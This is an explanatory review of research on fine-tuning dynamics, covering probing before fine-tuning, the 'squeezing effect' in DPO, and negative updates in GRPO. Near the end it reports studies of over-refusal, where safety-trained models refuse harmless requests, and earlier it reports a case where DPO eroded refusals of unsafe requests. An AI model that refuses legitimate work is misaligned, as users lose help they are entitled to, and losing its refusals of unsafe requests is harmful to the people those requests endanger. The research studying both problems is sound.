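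Ren and colleagues suggest three further methods for when the sweep isn't enough. The first helps when the head fits the training labels within a few epochs but the features still need some adaptation. It uses smoothed labels during probing and one-hot labels during fine-tuning, so a gap remains between the head's predictions and the fine-tuning labels however long probing lasts. With ten classes and a weight of 0.1 on the uniform part, a fully converged head's predictions are still about 0.095 away from each one-hot label.

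After 200 epochs of probing, smoothed labels did better than one-hot labels in eight of the table's ten rows and better than the chosen τ in five. The authors recommend label smoothing when head accuracy quickly passes 90%, but the table gives little support for that threshold. Four of the five improvements over the chosen τ came from heads below 90%, and smoothing did worse than the chosen τ for one of the two heads above 90%. Smoothing did worst on Flowers102 with the CIFAR-10 backbone, where the head could not learn the labels.

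Anyone who smooths labels in fine-tuning should smooth them at least as much in probing. Otherwise the head starts out more confident than its new targets, and fine-tuning begins by lowering the probability of the correct class. On STL10, with a backbone pretrained on ImageNet labels, validation accuracy was 97.58% with no smoothing, 97.92% with smoothing only in probing, and 97.04% with smoothing only in fine-tuning, although the features moved the most in that last run.

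A two-layer head is for the opposite problem, where the features need little change but a linear head fits the labels too poorly to prevent larger changes. Ren and colleagues tested it on DomainNet, a dataset with the same object classes in several visual styles. On sketches, with a SimCLR backbone, the larger head raised head accuracy from 78.2% to 94.9% and final accuracy from 61.5% to 63.8%. But with a backbone pretrained on ImageNet labels, it lowered final accuracy by 0.7 to 2.9 points in all three styles they tried. A larger head also takes longer to settle, which prolongs the phase of inconsistent directions if probing is short.

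The third method gives the last layers of the backbone new random weights and treats them as part of the head. This makes sense if the new task needs simple features such as edges but not the more specialised features of later layers. The best result was on Quickdraw, the DomainNet style made up of rough line drawings, where reinitialising the last three blocks of a SimCLR backbone raised accuracy from 59.7% to 68.1%. For photographs, the same change lowered accuracy from 78.1% to 76.7%.

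The right choice also depends on the backbone. When the backbone was pretrained on ImageNet labels, reinitialising layers didn't help in any of the three styles. The intact backbone reached 69.5% on Quickdraw, more than the best SimCLR result. Ren and colleagues give reinitialising layers the lowest priority because it is hard to know in advance which features a task needs.

### Later tests of probing before fine-tuning

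Tomihari and Sato (2024) wrote the most detailed follow-up on language models, *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*. They applied a similar kernel analysis to RoBERTa, using 13 text classification datasets, and found that probing also changes the size of the head's weights. On RTE, where the task is to decide whether one text follows from another, probing raised the norm of the weights from 0.78 to 31.0, while ordinary fine-tuning left it at 0.78.

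The head grows during probing because larger logits reduce the cross-entropy loss once most predictions are right, and only the head is being trained. With a larger head, small changes in the features cause large changes in the logits, so the features need to move less to fit the labels. Tomihari and Sato tested this by rescaling heads before fine-tuning. Larger heads almost always led to smaller feature changes, and probed heads led to smaller changes than random heads of the same size. In the example above, increasing the head's length from 1 to 3 at f = 0 also cuts the squared distance from 0.25 to 0.09.

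The energy account therefore needs a correction. Changing τ changes both the initial error and the size of the head, but the 2023 bound includes head size only through a constant, even though that constant grows with the head. The linear proof's assumption of a constant kernel is also hard to defend if probing can enlarge the head this much.

Large heads can also make predictions overconfident. On RTE, the worst calibration error in any band of confidence was 64% with probing and 53% without. Dividing the logits by a temperature chosen on validation data reduced these to 14% and 26%. Tomihari and Sato obtained their heads from regularised logistic regression, which gives a converged solution directly. Their results favour probing over no probing, but they didn't test stopping it earlier.

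Work from 2025 also mostly concerns whether to probe at all. In federated learning, many clients train a shared model without pooling their data, and each may then fine-tune its own copy. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) found that probing first reduced feature distortion and gave better accuracy across all clients' data at the same local loss. *BIRD* (2025) treats the two-stage method as a standard baseline for transferring robustness from one model to another.

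Tomal and colleagues (2025) combined probing in language models with LoRA, which fine-tunes small added matrices while the original weights stay frozen. They trained the head first, then the LoRA matrices, and finally both together briefly. This outperformed standard LoRA on five Bangla benchmarks with four compact models. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of probing length, and direct evidence for stopping early still comes mainly from the 2023 experiments.

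Other work also supports the general idea that features can change too little as well as too much. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that limiting how far a language model's weights move reduces forgetting but also limits what the model can learn. The balance depends on pretraining. A one-billion-parameter model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse after instruction tuning than an earlier version trained on 2.3 trillion, because longer pretraining had made it more sensitive to changes in its weights. Instruction tuning normally keeps the pretrained output layer, so there is no random head to prepare. Springer and colleagues instead controlled the amount of change through the learning rate.

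Dominé (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, reached a similar conclusion by analysing a simplified linear network. The analysis identifies four regimes of fine-tuning, which differ in how much the network reuses old features and learns new ones. Which regime generalises best depends on how the network was pretrained, how many features the new task uses and how far these overlap with the old ones. In an experiment with ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, the scale of the reinitialised weights also affected generalisation after fine-tuning. Like Tomihari and Sato's results, this suggests that the size of the new head's weights matters as well as the number of epochs spent training the head.

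## Applying the same analysis to language model fine-tuning

A language model is also a classifier. At each position in a text, it gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, so the update formula should apply to it too. Ren's thesis traces the decomposition, and the practice of following individual predictions through training, to the 2022 paper. It treats the 2023 paper, which applied the decomposition to hidden features, as a separate branch. Ren moved to language models after *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, a 2024 paper he wrote with Sutherland and others about models that learn from model-written text. The decomposition is not central to that paper, but the paper showed biases growing from one round to the next, and Ren wanted to know how a model changes during fine-tuning.

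Ren and Sutherland (2024) took up that question in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, which won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICLR 2025.

### From single labels to whole answers

The paper covers two kinds of fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce a given answer to each prompt, with cross-entropy loss on every token. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses two answers per prompt, one that annotators preferred and one they rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen reference model, usually the SFT model.

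The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. At 0.5 per token, a 100-token answer has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. Ren and Sutherland track log-probabilities instead, because these add up across tokens. In this form, the softmax term A means that a token's log-probability rises only if its logit rises by more than the probability-weighted average logit does.

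Each token also depends on the tokens before it. During this kind of training, the model predicts every token from the dataset's own earlier tokens, and a mask hides the later ones. Ren and Sutherland could therefore treat the prompt and answer together as one input. For token m of an observed answer o, a step on a training answer u gives

log q_new(o)_m − log q(o)_m ≈ η · Σ_l A(o)_m · K(o,u)_{m,l} · (target(u) − q(u))_l

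where l runs over the tokens of u. Every token in the training answer can thus affect every token in the observed one.

DPO adds updates that push an answer down. Leaving out the sums over tokens, its version is

log q_new(o) − log q(o) ≈ η · β(1 − a) · A(o) · [K(o,u⁺) · gap(u⁺) − K(o,u⁻) · gap(u⁻)]

Here u⁺ and u⁻ are the prompt with the preferred and rejected answers, respectively, and β is a fixed setting. The number a starts at 0.5 and approaches 1 as the model separates the two answers better than the reference does, so the updates shrink for pairs the model already separates well.

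### Following answers during supervised fine-tuning

Because it is impossible to track every possible answer, Ren and Sutherland followed 14 types of response for each of 500 training prompts. These included the preferred and rejected answers, rephrasings of both, the preferred answer to a different prompt, unrelated English sentences and scrambled words. They trained on 5,000 examples from Anthropic-HH or UltraFeedback, two datasets of prompts with preferred and rejected answers. They used six small models, four from the Pythia family with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion.

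During SFT, the log-probability of the preferred answer rose throughout. The log-probabilities of rephrasings rose at first and then fell, as did those of rejected answers, which were never used in training. The log-probability of scrambled text fell from the start. The kernel explains the early rise, because a training step on one answer also raises the probability of similar answers. Ren attributes the later fall to the shrinking gap between the model's prediction and the target, as in the zig-zag path. This explanation is weaker, because a smaller gap reduces both the upward effect on similar answers and the downward effect on everything else. The mix of shared and differing tokens probably matters too.

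The timing of the fall is better evidence. Preferred answers from the test set, which resemble the training answers in tone and purpose, generally began to fall later than unrelated English sentences. This is what one would expect if similarity to the training answers counteracts the fall.

The log-probability of the preferred answer to a different prompt kept rising, even though that answer didn't address the current question. According to Ren, training on the current prompt and training on the answer's own prompt both raise it. This might explain one kind of hallucination, in which a model takes a phrase from one context and uses it wrongly in another. Ren's example is code that imports a function called "fscore" from the scikit-learn library. The function doesn't exist, but the word appears in online discussions of the F1 score. Ren and Sutherland call this explanation "hypothetical",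 and their experiment measured the probability of mismatched answers, not the number of false statements in generated text.

### The squeezing effect

Lowering one answer's probability can affect all the others. Suppose four possible next tokens have probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and training lowers the last one. If the learning rate times K is the identity matrix, the logits change by q − target, the reverse of the usual gap.

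| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Change in logit | +0.70 | +0.20 | +0.09 | −0.99 |
| Probability after | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.002 |

Token 4 could lose at most 0.01 in probability, but token 1 gained about 0.10. Nearly all of that gain came from tokens 2 and 3, which the step did not target. Their logits rose, but a token gained probability in this step only if its logit rose by more than 0.56, and only token 1's did. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

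When the step pushes against token 1 instead, the probabilities become about 0.60, 0.28, 0.11 and 0.012, so every other token gains. Pushing down an output spreads probability out if that output was likely and concentrates it if the output was unlikely. For a softmax classifier with fixed features, Ren and Sutherland show that the probability of the targeted output always falls and that of the most likely other output always rises. The squeeze is stronger when the distribution is already peaked, as it often is in a pretrained model.

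They use this to explain a known puzzle about DPO. After long training, the preferred and rejected answers often both become less likely, even as the difference between them keeps growing. Training on a pair strongly raises the probability of its preferred answer. But every other pair in the dataset also contains a rejected answer, and making that answer less likely squeezes probability towards outputs that were already likely. Each of these effects is small, but thousands of them add up, and they grow during training because the rejected answers become less likely.

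To find where the probability went, Ren and Sutherland looked at the model's most likely token at each position, given the preceding tokens of the preferred answer. The log-probability of these tokens rose during DPO, while that of every other response they tracked fell. Even the log-probability of scrambled text fell much faster than under SFT with the same learning rate. Too much confidence in tokens that were already likely could also explain why some models start repeating phrases after DPO.

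### An objection from paired updates

Applying the four-token example to DPO is a problem because DPO always pairs a push down with a push up. If training raises token 2 and lowers token 4 by equal steps, the two q terms cancel and the logits change by (0, +1, 0, −1). The probabilities become about 0.52, 0.41, 0.07 and 0.003. The preferred token's probability doubles and the most likely token's probability falls, which is the opposite of squeezing.

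Ren accepts this in the thesis and credits Noam Razin and colleagues with pointing out that a single step cannot explain the full effect. But Ren replies that the cancellation requires both answers to have the same preceding text. If one answer begins "I think" and the other "I don't believe", only the first predictions share a context. Ren tested this in a toy model with 16 tokens, where each prediction depends only on the previous token. Training on random positive sequences alone flattened the distributions, but adding equally strong negative sequences made them more peaked. This shows that squeezing can still occur when positive and negative answers are paired, but the experiment does not measure how much of the fall in real DPO it causes.

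Razin and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, argue instead that the preferred answer's probability falls when its hidden features are too similar to those of the rejected answer. They scored preference pairs by this similarity and trained three models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. The probability of the preferred answers fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in groups with low scores. Simpler measures, such as the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, did not predict the fall.

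Their most serious example involved training models to refuse unsafe requests. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop. The models had written both answers in each pair, so the rejected answers were probably not very unlikely, and the squeezing effect alone would not predict such a large failure.

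The two explanations can fit into the same formula. If the logits are z = W·h and training can change both W and h, the kernel for a single prediction is

K = ‖h‖² · I + W · Wᵀ

The four-token example keeps only the first term. The second term raises any token whose row in W points in the same direction as the preferred token's row minus the rejected token's row. In one of Razin and colleagues' experiments, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" sharply raised the probability of "Yes". So probability can move to an answer with the opposite meaning, not only to the one that was already most likely. Ren lists a related limitation of the thesis, which mostly considers the overall size of K, although K can also change the direction of an update.

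### Training on both answers first

If pushing down unlikely answers causes the trouble, one remedy is to make the rejected answers more likely before DPO starts. Ren and Sutherland ran SFT on both the preferred and rejected answers, then ran ordinary DPO. They compared the result with the usual procedure, which runs SFT on the preferred answers only, by asking ChatGPT and Claude 3 which model's responses were more helpful. The table shows how often each judge chose the new method's responses.

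| Epochs of DPO | ChatGPT | Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The new method starts slightly behind the baseline, as expected after training on worse answers, and then overtakes it. The size of the benefit varies by judge, and Claude's preference after two epochs is close to even. The training curves provide more direct evidence for the mechanism. With the new method, the sequence of most likely tokens lost probability when DPO began, and the probabilities of the other responses fell more slowly. Ren warns that the method could be unsafe if the rejected answers contain harmful material, because SFT would first teach the model to produce those answers.

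The same reasoning may explain why DPO often works better with answers sampled from the current model. Those answers are more likely to begin with, so lowering their probability causes less squeezing.

### Negative updates in reinforcement learning

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The model writes several answers to a question and a checker marks each one right or wrong. Training then raises the probability of every token in the right answers and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones. Since the model has just written these answers itself, squeezing should be a smaller problem than in DPO with a fixed dataset.

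Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, found that right answers could gain very little probability, or even lose some, after a GRPO update. They reset the model before each question, made one update and measured the change in the right answers' probability. They then repeated the update without the wrong answers. The gains were usually much larger, often several times as large, though for some questions they were smaller.

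The main cause they identified is that wrong answers often contain correct reasoning. In one example, the question is how many primes below 30 are odd. The wrong answer lists the primes correctly, then leaves one out of the count and gives 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalises the correct steps along with the mistake, which lowers the probability of right answers that contain the same steps.

Deng and colleagues therefore reduced the penalty on tokens in wrong answers that most resemble right answers. Their score multiplies the similarity of two tokens' hidden features by the similarity of their prediction errors, so it is closer to Razin and colleagues' explanation than to the squeezing effect. The score also has some predictive value. For two models, five or six of the ten highest-scoring questions were among the ten most affected by the problem, compared with about two for a random ranking.

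| Model | GRPO | GRPO with reduced penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 11.72% | 12.66% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 26.96% | 28.48% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.14% | 41.94% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.88% | 36.30% |

These figures are averages over five mathematics benchmarks. The average improved for every model, but some benchmarks are very small. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, one extra correct answer on the 30 questions of AIME 2024 accounts for almost all of the improvement. Ignoring wrong answers altogether lowered that model's average to 39.84%, so negative updates are useful overall even if some do harm.

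*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that use search tools. It identifies two conditions that make the problem worse: wrong answers to which the model assigns low probability, and wrong answers whose features resemble those of right ones. The first is similar to the condition behind the squeezing effect, and the second to the one in Razin and colleagues' explanation, which suggests that both mechanisms contribute.

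### Uses by other groups

Most later work uses the squeezing effect to motivate a new training method. In *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), Zhang, Cai and colleagues adapted DPO for models that process images and text. Their version reduces the push against a rejected answer as that answer becomes less likely. They argue that DPO's own factor, 1 − a, shrinks too slowly. With a 72-billion-parameter model, their method scored 89.6% on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, compared with 84.9% for ordinary DPO and 87.2% for the best alternative.

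The method works well on those benchmarks, but the results do little to test the theory it draws on. The method also includes an earlier SFT stage, which Zhang and colleagues say keeps rejected answers from becoming too unlikely. However, the loss they give does the opposite, because it penalizes rejected answers for becoming too likely.

Several papers from 2026 look more closely at the squeezing effect itself. *Gradient-Gated DPO* reproduces the redistribution of probability in a simple classifier, which supports the view that it comes from the softmax and is not specific to language models. The paper treats negative updates as a necessary part of preference learning and proposes weakening them only where an answer is already very unlikely. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* traces the problem to directions in which the loss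 curves steeply, where negative updates make errors grow fastest. It uses "squeezing effect" to mean any fall in the preferred answer's probability, which blurs the distinction between Ren and Sutherland's mechanism and the outcome they wanted to explain.

In reinforcement learning, squeezing may leave a model with fewer approaches to try. *SPS* (2026) describes this problem in GRPO and tracks how often at least one of 128 attempts succeeds. In *Force Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Ren presents a related method, SimKO by Ruotian Peng and colleagues, as an application of learning dynamics. SimKO spreads the reward for a right answer over several likely tokens, and for wrong answers it penalises the most likely token.

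Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing the theory in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* because they measured the kernel. They studied over-refusal, where a model trained to refuse harmful requests also refuses harmless ones that sound similar, such as how to kill a Python process. They applied the decomposition to the first token of the response, which largely determines whether the model refuses. The kernel between harmful prompts and similar harmless ones was high and stayed fairly stable throughout safety training. This fits the prediction that learning to refuse one kind of prompt will spread to the other, though they used only 25 prompts of each kind.

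Lu and colleagues then added a training stage before safety training that separates the two kinds of prompt in the model's hidden features. They report fewer unnecessary refusals with little loss of safety or general ability. They took the harmless prompts for the new stage from XSTest, one of their five over-refusal benchmarks, so the other four are a fairer test.
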